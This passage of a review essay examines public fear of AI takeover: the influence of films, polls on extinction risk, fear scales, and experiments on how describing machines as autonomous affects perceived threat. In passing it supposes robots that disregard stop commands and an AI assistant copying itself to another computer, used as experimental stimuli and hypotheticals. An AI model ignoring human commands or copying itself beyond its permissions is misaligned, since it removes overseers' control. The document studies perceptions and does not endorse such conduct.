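Young and Carpenter came closer to testing the effect of frightening fiction. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Some questions called the weapons "killer robots", the label that campaigners for a ban use. Before giving their opinion of the weapons, half of the sample answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The other half answered those questions afterwards. Young and Carpenter reported in Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference to opinions in the sample as a whole.

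People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. It is the best evidence here that frightening fiction can shape an attitude to machines, because the researchers, not the viewers, chose the order of the questions. But it applies to a small part of the population, and researchers who test many subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance. The result also doesn't show why these viewers react as they do. They may have learned their fear from the films, or the questions may have reminded them of arguments they had thought about for years.

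When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons against leaving decisions about killing to machines. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it", although she thought the label helped them get media coverage. Her conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. A question about films is a weak reminder to someone who has known about the Terminator since childhood, and the lack of a further reaction cannot show what that person would think if the films had never existed. Opposition to autonomous weapons also combines fear of a machine takeover with fear of how armies will use the weapons.

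### Films as a source of examples

Perhaps everyone has absorbed the story of machines turning against humans. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight still referred to it. One man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew about robot takeovers from friends or internet jokes. Comparing viewers with non-viewers will therefore underestimate any effect of the stories, because the non-viewers have heard them too.

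Vicsek and Pinter separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of likelihood, and asked in another part of the interview what would probably happen. The students easily described bad futures, though about a third just named a film, as in "Like the Matrix!", and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer, and often included little more than robots doing the washing-up at home.

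Few of the students believed in their own dystopias. They thought films exaggerate because a story needs conflict, and they generally thought anything like a machine uprising was 100 or 200 years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic and only six dismissed it entirely. The usual view was that it exaggerates a real problem. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

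This suggests that films give people a ready example to use when someone asks what could go wrong, rather than implanting the fear. The example nearly always involves machines with aims of their own. A researcher who asks for the worst case will hear about *The Terminator*, and might mistake the answer for a prediction. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

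Fiction mattered less in the later interviews. By 2024 many of the students had used ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. The chatbot's fluency made the films seem less far-fetched to some students and more exaggerated to others. The interviewers met different students in each wave, all young, urban and educated, so the change might partly reflect who took part. Still, the change fits the evidence from the New York Times that people adjust their ideas of AI when AI changes.

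### Japan and its friendly robots

People who blame stories for the fear often point to Japan, where the best-known fictional robot, Astro Boy, is a hero. In 2007 the foreign ministry named him its envoy for safe overseas travel, and one city lists him as a registered citizen. Barthelmess and Furbach contrast this with the West and offer several reasons for the difference.

One reason for Japan's different view of robots is religious. Traditional Shinto has no counterpart to the ban on acting like God that is thought to lie behind the Western stories. It holds that everything has a spiritual essence, including lifeless objects and hence robots. The Japanese robot pioneer Makoto Nishimura wrote in 1928 that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are its grandchildren. Another reason is that industrial growth after the Second World War improved living conditions in Japan, so Japanese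 workers had no cause to smash machines as English workers had done.

Barthelmess and Furbach take another reason for the fear of robots from the historian Bruce Mazlish. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud cast doubt on the rule of reason. Thinking machines threaten the last barrier, between mind and body. On this account, Western people fear robots because they have suffered three such humiliations and expect another, while Eastern cultures did not go through the first three and so do not fear a fourth.

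These explanations assume a difference in fear that has yet to be demonstrated. A cartoon character's official honours show that he is popular, but popularity is a poor guide to whether people would trust a machine that nobody could switch off. When the robotics researcher Karl MacDorman compared university staff in Japan and the United States, he could not establish any difference in their attitudes. Barthelmess and Furbach report this result with regret and suggest that the participants were too highly educated to be typical. They could be right, and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. But the only measurement they cite does not support the difference they are trying to explain.

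Differences in national storytelling are also hard to isolate. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) compared France, India, Japan and the United States in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* because earlier research had mapped stories about AI but had not established in depth whether stories about AI weapons resonate in different countries. Vicsek and Pinter's students in Budapest mentioned Hollywood films but no Hungarian ones. A Japanese viewer can likewise grow up with both Astro Boy and the Terminator. News coverage does vary by region. The study that counted agentic language found more emphasis on risk and ethics in Europe and North America, and more on education and industry in Asia. Those differences could come from economic policy or from what local companies make, and the finding covers Asia as a whole rather than Japan.

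Even a clear finding that Japanese people fear robots less would not show that stories are the cause, because Barthelmess and Furbach's religious and economic explanations predict the same result. The religious explanation would also be a problem for part (b) of the framing claim, that seeing human-like self-rule in a machine raises fear. If believing that a robot has a spirit makes people calmer, then seeing an inner life in a machine can reassure people as well as frighten them, and part (b) could not hold everywhere.

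Barthelmess and Furbach conclude from their history that robots pose no real menace, because the fear of them comes from culture and religion. But the source of a fear does not determine whether it is justified. They also make an exception for robots built to harm people, such as armed drones, which they want banned because drone strikes had already killed civilians.

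## What surveys show people fear

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of all respondents, 38% are very concerned and 35% are somewhat concerned. The question does not specify how AI would threaten survival. Someone who imagines terrorists designing a virus with AI can give the same answer as someone who imagines machines rebelling, so fear of a takeover is probably only part of what the 73% measures.

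### Machines acting alone and people misusing them

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More people chose humans, by 52% to 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

More than a third of Americans may fear an AI takeover, because respondents who feared both takeover and human misuse of AI had to pick one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted with YouGov between 16 and 18 September, that asked about the two worries separately. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others, so some respondents must have had both worries. A survey that made them choose would count many of them only as fearing misuse.

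Many Americans worry about the people behind AI. Nearly nine in ten American adults told Gallup that foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). In May 2026, 78% of respondents told CBS News (2026) that AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. Johnson and Verdicchio wanted people to direct their anxiety at investors and designers, and much of the public already does, while still worrying about the machines.

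Some survey questions don't separate people misusing AI from AI acting on its own. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Those respondents may have been thinking of criminals using AI, or of AI breaking into computers without being told to.

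Questions about human control are also hard to interpret. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The figure comes from a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted between 24 and 28 September, according to Boston 25 News. People can want human control because they object to a computer turning down loan applications, without fearing that machines will turn against humans. They can also think a precaution is important without expecting the disaster, as most people do with fire brigades.

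### Where takeover ranks among other worries

In the October poll that The Pulse of NH carried, people rated five possible consequences of the growth of AI. The largest share saw a high risk of hacking, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). A third saw a high risk of human extinction, the smallest share.

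Extinction differs from takeover, since machines could rule people without killing them all. The worry about losing the ability to make decisions is perhaps closer to the subject of autonomy, though it concerns human autonomy. People could lose that ability without any hostile machine, by letting programs think for them. Nearly twice as many people rated this loss a high risk as said the same of extinction.

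Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how much they fear a long list of things. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) shows that 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, about as many as feared air pollution (48.3%) and far fewer than feared corrupt government officials (69.1%). By spring 2026, fears about AI had entered the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third and fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh, while harm to the environment, jobs and personal relationships ranked lower. None of these is a fear of takeover, but the ranking includes only what the researchers put on the list, so it can't show that people fear takeover less than the listed items.

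Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, also put economic worries first in an Associated Press interview published by Fortune. He worried most about job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

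People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may still not treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In that poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI.

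Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Alternatively, some of the 27% may never have thought about the question before and may have given an answer they don't fully believe. The students in Budapest, who could easily describe a robot uprising but rarely expected one, fit either explanation.

### Why estimates range from 9% to 73%

The share of people who seem to fear that AI will end humanity depends heavily on the question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll that asked how large the chance of this was. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, who run the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in the United States, asked people in 2023 whether they agreed with a statement about extinction (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). Rethink Priorities,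 a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain in summer 2024 to write down the three things most likely to make humanity extinct in the next 100 years. It compared their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list.

| Question | Place and date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
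| At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | About two-thirds | Landymore |
| Agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | US, 2023 | 48% | Anthis and colleagues |
| "High risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | US, October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
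| Choose AI or robots from a list of causes of extinction | Great Britain, 2023 | 17% | Rethink Priorities |
| Name AI or robots unprompted as a cause of extinction | Great Britain, 2024 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |

The surveys were done at different times and in different countries, so some of the range may reflect differences in opinion. But a person whose opinion stayed the same could be counted in some of these percentages and not in others. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will end humanity by 2100. That was roughly the median answer in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, although the most common answer was only about 1%. She also considers nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more dangerous than AI, and thinks that if AI does end humanity, somebody will probably have used it as a weapon.

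Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If a pollster asks whether she is concerned that AI could threaten human survival, she says yes, because a 15% chance frightens her. If asked whether extinction is likely, she says no. If she has to choose whether misuse of AI or machines acting alone worries her more, she picks misuse. If asked to name three likely causes of extinction, she lists nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. Depending on the question, she would count as worried about AI, as more worried about the people using it, or as not afraid of it.

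Britons named several other dangers more often than AI. In the open question, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, while 9% mentioned AI. The Existential Risk Observatory got similar results when it asked an open question elsewhere, with about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioning AI. When Britons chose from YouGov's list, nuclear war came first, at 55%, ahead of climate change at 38%. Nuclear war also came first, at 55%, when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans pick up to three causes.

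However, people seem much more likely to name AI when they see it on a list. On the British list, AI received almost half as many choices as climate change, but in the open question it received less than a sixth as many mentions. People tended to pick only two items from the list, while nearly everyone wrote down three of their own, so that difference alone should have raised AI's figure in the open question. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the danger plausible. It also suggests that they may have thought of AI but been afraid of looking silly, and that seeing it on a list reassures them that it is a respectable answer.

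Even the open question doesn't isolate fear of a takeover. The researchers counted any mention of AI or robots, so they put someone who wrote "AI" because of its possible use in war in the same category as someone who expected an uprising.

The 2023 AIMS result is similarly ambiguous. In that survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 5% of those who answered must have agreed with both. They might have been thinking of misuse, since people could keep control of AI and still destroy themselves with it. They might also have tended to agree with any statement they were given, a well-known weakness of agree-or-disagree questions.

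### Scales for the fear of robots and AI

Psychologists usually prefer several questions to one, because a single answer can depend on a chance choice of words. Liang and Lee made a four-item scale for what they called the fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence. They used data from the Chapman survey, which asked people how afraid they were of:

- robots that decide and act for themselves
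- robots taking over people's jobs
- artificial intelligence in general
- people relying on AI to get work done

Respondents gave each answer on a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). Liang and Lee concluded that roughly a quarter of Americans had a heightened level of this fear, and other researchers still cite that result.

The average score on this scale is a weaker measure of fear of a robot takeover than the scale's name suggests. Only the first of the four items describes a machine acting on its own, and even that item could apply to a robot vacuum cleaner. Two people with different fears could also both average 3.0. A factory worker might answer 1, 4, 3 and 4 because he is very afraid of losing his job but not at all afraid of robots that decide for themselves. A retired woman might answer 4, 1, 4 and 3 because she fears such robots and has no job to lose.

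Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, make a related criticism. Liang and Lee had to work with a broad questionnaire about all kinds of fears, so some of their items concern AI in general, one concerns the economy, and others concern particular things a machine might do. Two items mention robots and the other two mention AI, but many people conflate the two. A British survey found that a quarter of the population did. Researchers therefore can't tell whether someone answering a question about AI is picturing a robot.

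Kieslich and colleagues also distinguish threat from fear. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, an applicant judges how likely it is to turn him down, how much that would hurt him and whether he could do anything about it, but he probably isn't afraid of the computer. According to the theory they draw on, people become afraid when a threat seems serious and they see no good way to cope with it. Circumstances matter, as in their example of a tiger, which is much less frightening in a zoo than in the wild. The evidence for this theory is mixed, but if it is right, believing that nobody could switch a machine off might be enough to make people afraid of it, whatever they thought about its mind.

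Their own scale measures how threatening people find AI when it does four jobs: recognising something, predicting what will happen, recommending what to do, and deciding by itself. They tested it on 891 Germans, using examples in which AI assessed loan applications, job applicants or medical patients. How threatening the respondents found the AI depended on how autonomous it was. In medicine, for instance, they were not especially worried about an AI that diagnosed an illness, predicted its course or recommended a therapy, but they were more apprehensive about one that chose the treatment on its own.

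This bears on part (b) of the framing claim, that understanding machine autonomy as human-like self-rule raises fear. An AI can choose a treatment without a will of its own if the hospital doesn't require a doctor to approve the choice. This is autonomy in the engineer's sense. Some of the German respondents may still have pictured something more human when they read about an AI that decides, but the scale had no question about this. The threat it measured was a bad decision about a loan, a job or an illness, rather than the end of human rule.

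### Fears in people's own words

Open questions let people say what they fear without suggesting answers. Researchers in Finland asked 391 employees, most of them in Britain and the United States, to describe their fears about working with physical robots in the future. All had already worked with such machines, including packaging, laboratory and service robots. The question assumed that they had fears, and 326 described at least one, while 65 said they had none.

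The researchers sorted the answers into nine main types. Job loss and changes to people's roles came up 165 times, unreliable machines 94 times and safety 61 times. Robot takeover and threats to people's identity and skills each came up 31 times, and war and weapons five times. If each mention came from a different person, about 8% of the employees brought up takeover. A similar share of Britons named AI as a cause of extinction, but they were answering a very different question. The researchers warn against generalising from their counts because they recruited the employees through an online panel.

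The 31 included some people who expected robots to take over the world of work, which is not what a robot takeover usually means, as well as people who expected an "AI uprising" or thought humans might become the robots' servants. The safety category included employees who feared that a robot would injure someone, although an injury from a machine nobody could stop would, like a takeover, involve a loss of human control.

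One employee feared that robots would "become autonomous and turn against humans". Many robots are already autonomous by the engineers' main measure, because they run without an operator. The employee seems to have meant a change that has yet to happen and that would come just before a revolt. Another employee worried that machines would have interests and goals of their own that were incompatible with humanity's. These two, at least, understood machine autonomy the way Johnson and Verdicchio said non-experts do.

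Most of the others had more ordinary complaints. One said even a simple floor-cleaning robot was extremely unreliable, and several worried that robots would make mistakes without anyone noticing. Only a few worried about robots looking too human. People who work every day with a machine that keeps breaking down may find it hard to imagine that machine taking over the world, so people who have never worked with a robot might answer differently.

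### What people think AI is like

Surveys can measure fairly directly whether people understand machine autonomy as human-like self-rule, which is part (a) of the framing claim. The most detailed figures come from the 2023 AIMS survey, in which Anthis and colleagues asked 1,099 Americans to what extent large language models had various capacities, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The average was 57.7 for thinking analytically and 31.9 for having feelings. The capacities that matter most for a takeover fell in between, at 44.1 for seeking power, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 41.6 for deciding their own goals.

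So on average, people did not flatly deny that a chatbot sets its own goals, but they were far from convinced. An average of 42 could mean that everyone answered 42, or that 42% of people answered 100 and the rest answered 0. Part (a) would be only weakly true of anyone in the first case, but true of almost half the population in the second. Many people may also have left the slider near the middle because they had no idea. In the AIMS survey, 18.8% of people said that some existing AI was sentient, meaning that it could have good or bad experiences, while 42.2% said none was and 39.0% were not sure.

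The way the researchers described AI may have affected the answers. They told people that robots and AIs were "intelligent entities built by humans", but that large language models were "algorithms" that recognise, summarise and generate text. People rated large language models lower than robots and AIs on every capacity measured for both. The wording may not be the reason, because the ratings came from two separate samples and a chatbot is different from a robot. But a survey that calls AI an entity is a poor way to find out whether people would think of it as one unprompted.

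None of these questions asked what people take "autonomous" to mean. One answer in the Quinnipiac University Poll's forced choice mentioned "autonomous AI agents", but someone could choose it while thinking of either a program left running overnight or a machine that rebels by its own will. The surveys therefore support a modest version of part (a): some people credit AI with goals and motives of its own, many are unsure, and a few explicitly connect autonomy with revolt. They do not show that people usually understand the word this way.

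Surveys are much less useful for showing whether the idea of autonomy drives the fear, because they record beliefs and fears at the same moment. If a poll found that people who credit AI with motives are also more afraid of it, the belief might have caused the fear. But frightened people might also imagine motives to explain their fear, as the psychologist Iris Berent suggests, or a news report about an AI system that broke its rules might have produced both. Similarly, the Chapman survey found that heavy users of AI worry about it less, but the Marketplace reporter David Brancaccio could not tell from the data whether use had reassured them or whether optimists use AI more. Even among daily users, 48% are worried about AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

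Repeated surveys help a little by showing whether beliefs and fears change together. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of Americans who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in that period in how far people thought the average AI has intentions or the average computer has a mind of its own. If fear depended mainly on those beliefs, they would probably have risen too.

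But people's ratings of AI's emotions and feelings rose by two or three points out of 100, and ratings of its analytical thinking rose by more than four. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys. It could have frightened people by seeming more like a person, by seeming more capable, or by starting a public argument about whether AI was dangerous, and the survey figures would look much the same in each case.

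## Experiments that describe machines as autonomous

Unlike a survey, an experiment can separate cause from effect, because it randomly assigns participants to read either that a machine is autonomous or that it depends on humans. But these experiments rarely isolate part (b) of the framing claim, that understanding machine autonomy as human-like self-rule raises fear, because the two descriptions usually differ in other respects too.

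### Robots that can disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots were not autonomous and could only follow commands. They then measured how much participants perceived a threat to human safety, jobs or resources (realistic threat) and to what makes humans distinctive (identity threat).

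People who watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as more threatening in both ways. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. The attitude questions covered feelings such as unease and nervousness about social and emotional dealings with robots, according to Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*

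Identity threat is the less obvious kind, because a robot can cause it without hurting anybody or taking a job. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions*, argue that social robots lead people to question what makes humans unique. They cite a study in which 900 Japanese people commented on videos of humanlike robots in everyday life. Many comments expressed fear that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots' presence would threaten human relations, human identity and humanity in general. These comments are another reason to doubt that friendly fictional robots have made Japanese people unafraid of real ones.

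In the American experiment, realistic threat and identity threat both helped explain why the autonomous robots produced more negative attitudes, and realistic threat was often the stronger explanation. If autonomy frightened people mainly by making robots seem like rival persons, identity threat should probably have been stronger. But realistic threat covers both safety and jobs, so the result doesn't show how many people feared harm from the robots and how many feared unemployment. As with the film about the care robot, the researchers randomly assigned only the video, so people who already disliked robots may have scored high on both threat and negative attitudes.

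A larger problem is that the experiment described the autonomous robots as able to disregard commands. Engineers hardly ever mean this by autonomy, as Kim and colleagues' review of robotics papers showed. A machine that can ignore an order to stop is dangerous whatever goes on inside it, so someone can feel uneasy about it without mistaking it for a person. The viewers may have reacted to the robots' independence, their possible disobedience or both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people dislike the idea of a machine they can't command, but weaker evidence that the idea of autonomy frightens them.

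### What people mean by autonomy

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, first ran three pilot studies with 374 American adults to find out what people understand by "autonomy". In one, 124 people defined the word in their own words, mentioning independence, freedom, decision-making and control. In another, 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with autonomy. The core set included free will, independence from others, self-control, changing one's goals and making one's own choices.

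These answers are relevant to part (a) of the framing claim, that people understand machine autonomy as human-like self-rule. Some people listed free will, which Johnson and Verdicchio said non-experts read into the word "autonomy". But the published account of the pilots doesn't make clear whether people were defining autonomy in general or the autonomy of a machine. Someone who listed free will may have been explaining what autonomy means for people, and may know that an autonomous vacuum cleaner doesn't have free will. The answers also agreed with scholarly definitions of autonomy, so these people had not misunderstood the word. To establish part (a), researchers would have to show that people attribute the same qualities to a machine when someone calls it autonomous.

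In the pilots, people associated sentience mainly with feelings such as pain and pleasure, but also with self-awareness and free will, so their ideas of sentience and autonomy overlap. If a story describes a machine that both feels and decides for itself, as *Ex Machina* does, a frightened viewer could be reacting to either quality.

### The fictional assistant Corion

To separate the two ideas, Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. All participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information.

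The first experiment varied only autonomy. One group read seven statements about what Corion could do, such as turning itself on at any time and acting completely independently of others. The other group read matching statements that it could not do these things. Each group also read an example in which a cool breeze cooled the room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on, decided to stop doing calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation.

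Everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues could stop. They then rated Corion's capacities and answered questions about AI in general. Three of the questions measured perceived harm, such as whether robots and AIs may harm future generations. Three others measured support for banning advanced kinds of AI.

People who read about the autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 74.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11.6 in the other group. They also perceived more harm from AI, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Support for bans did not differ significantly between the groups.

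If fear of AI depended mainly on the idea of autonomy, such a large change in perceived autonomy should have changed the fear more. One possible reason it didn't is that the ratings of autonomy were about Corion, whereas the questions about harm were about all robots and AIs, and people can find one assistant remarkable without changing their opinion of the rest. Another is that Corion does nothing alarming with its freedom. It reads about the weather, and then its boss treats it unfairly, which may make readers sympathise with it. The effect might have been much larger if Corion had copied itself to another computer, though the cause could then have been the copying rather than the autonomy.

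The comparison group causes another difficulty. One group read about a Corion that changes its own goals, and the other read about a Corion that can't turn itself on. The framing claim concerns the difference between human-like autonomy and what engineers usually mean by autonomy, which is working for hours without supervision on a task that the user has set. Neither group read about a Corion with the engineers' kind of autonomy. Neither group read a neutral description either, so the gap in perceived harm could arise partly because the helpless Corion reassured people.

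The second experiment replaced autonomy with sentience. In one version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the cool breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards, while in the other it felt nothing. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm about as much as describing it as autonomous had, and also raised support for bans. In the third and fourth experiments, each reader learned about both capacities, and Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, but sentience no longer did.

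| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (d) | Chance that someone who read about an autonomous Corion reports more harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | 58% | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | – | d = 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 57% | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 53% | Not significant |

Autonomy did not significantly change support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it, whereas Złotowski and colleagues found greater opposition to robotics research. Perhaps people support restrictions on machines that might disobey, but not on machines that only choose what to read. The studies also differed in age, materials and questions, so this explanation is a guess.

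### How large the effect is

The effect sizes in the table are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Pauketat and colleagues report d for the first two experiments. For the other two, one can work it out from F, a statistic that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. F grows with the number of participants, so a large F does not by itself mean a large effect. When two groups are about the same size, d is roughly

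d ≈ 2√(F/df)

where df, the degrees of freedom, is close to the number of participants. In the third experiment, F was 10.44 with 737 degrees of freedom, so d ≈ 2√(10.44/737) = 0.24. In the fourth, F was 4.10 with 1,447 degrees of freedom, so d ≈ 2√(4.10/1,447) = 0.11.

Suppose we pick at random one person who read about an autonomous Corion and one who read about a non-autonomous Corion. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the first person reports more harm is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d/√2. This is about 53% for d = 0.11, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the first experiment, where d was 3.20 for Corion's perceived autonomy, the chance that the first person rates Corion as more autonomous is about 99%.

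Small effects can still matter. Reading a description once, for a minute or two, may have less effect than years of news reports and conversations, and a slight shift in millions of people could change the result of a vote. But nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated descriptions add up, and people may also get used to them. The average effect of autonomy on perceived harm across the three experiments, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.16, which is far too small to explain why some people are very afraid of AI and others are not afraid at all.

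Pauketat and colleagues also combined all their results and found an average effect of about 0.7 for autonomy and 0.9 for sentience. These averages cover every outcome, including how autonomous and how sentient people thought Corion was, which changed far more than perceived harm did, so they do not measure fear.

### The word and the capacities

The materials in the first three experiments described what Corion could do and also used explicit labels such as "autonomy". Pauketat and colleagues removed the labels in the fourth because they suspected the words might clash with people's own ideas of what autonomy and sentience include. Perceived autonomy still differed between the groups by about 2.5 standard deviations, so describing a machine that starts itself and changes its goals was enough for people to recognise it as autonomous.

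The effect on perceived harm was 0.24 in the third experiment, which used the labels, and 0.11 in the fourth, which did not. Chance could easily produce this difference, so it does not show that the word "autonomy" caused more than half of the fear. A rough calculation gives overlapping plausible ranges of 0.09 to 0.38 for the third experiment and just above zero to 0.21 for the fourth. The experiments also took place at different times with different people. To test the word, researchers would have to give everyone the same list of capacities and randomly choose who also sees the word "autonomous".

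Other studies have varied wording more directly, though not the word "autonomous". Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, described decision-making software to different people under different names. The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. Wording can therefore influence opinions of a machine, but trusting a program to make a decision is very different from believing that machines won't take over. Even the label "killer robots" had no clear overall effect in Young and Carpenter's survey.

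So far, the experiments give more support to the view that people react to what a machine can do than to the view that they react to the word "autonomous". A supporter of the framing claim can answer that a machine that changes its own goals is what non-experts imagine when they hear the word. That may be true, but the experiments show that a description of human-like autonomy causes a little fear, not that engineers' vocabulary leads people to imagine such autonomy.

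### Why acting alone suggests a mind

People guess at what others think and feel to predict what they will do. Mind perception is the degree to which people credit an entity with a mind. Many psychologists divide it into agency, which covers thinking and planning, and experience, which covers sensing and feeling. People also perceive minds in animals, robots and language programs, though usually less in machines than in living things.

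Movement without an obvious outside cause encourages these guesses. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more sentience to simple figures on a screen after watching them move as if toward a goal. Ladak and colleagues describe a study in which children showed more moral concern for a robot that seemed to move by itself than for one that a person controlled. Someone who sees a robot vacuum turn away from a wall can predict its next move quite well by supposing that it wants to get past. This way of thinking is often useful even to a person who would deny that the machine wants anything.

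One explanation is that people apply social habits to computers automatically, without believing that computers are human. Researchers distinguish this from anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human characteristics to a machine. The distinction matters for part (a) of the framing claim because someone who thanks a chatbot out of habit may not believe it has a will, and only that belief would be a mistake about autonomy.

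The Corion experiments show that people infer sentience from independent action. The first experiment described autonomy in terms of starting, choosing and acting alone, but this description raised ratings of Corion's sentience by about 30 points out of 100 compared with the non-autonomous version. The reverse inference was stronger. Describing Corion's sensations and moods raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points.

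These inferences shrank when people had information about both capacities. In the third and fourth experiments, autonomy raised perceived sentience by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 1.3 standard deviations in the first. People seem to fill gaps in a description with what they would expect of a person, and mostly stop doing so when the description includes the missing information. If this holds outside experiments, an engineer may be able to correct people's impression of an autonomous program by explaining that it has no feelings and can't choose its own task, while still calling it autonomous.

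The same pattern could explain why sentience raised perceived harm only once. In the second experiment, readers knew that Corion had feelings but not whether it was autonomous. In the later experiments, the researchers told readers whether the machine was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that Corion seemed threatening in the second experiment because readers assumed it was autonomous, and their exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports this. They also point out that the third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news about AI had changed.

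If their suggestion is right, people are more wary of self-direction than of feelings, possibly because they regard self-direction as especially human. Research on what people consider essential to humanity has found that nonhumans threaten human distinctiveness more by sharing capacities such as autonomy than by sharing capacities such as pain, which people already attribute to chimpanzees and chickens. A simpler possibility is that a machine that starts itself and sets its own goals can do more damage than one that only has feelings. The Corion experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because their questions about harm did not separate identity threat from realistic threat.

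### Autonomous machines that people like

Independent action can also make a machine more appealing. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, described a home robot called VIVA, about as tall as a primary-school child and with animated eyes and a mouth, to German university students. They analysed answers from the 163 who passed attention checks. One version of the text called VIVA "very autonomous" and said it moved around the flat, proposed activities and drove to its charging station on its own initiative. The other called it "not very autonomous" and said it did these things on command. Each student also imagined coming home and wanting to relax. The more autonomous robot suggested playing music, while the less autonomous one waited for an order to play it.

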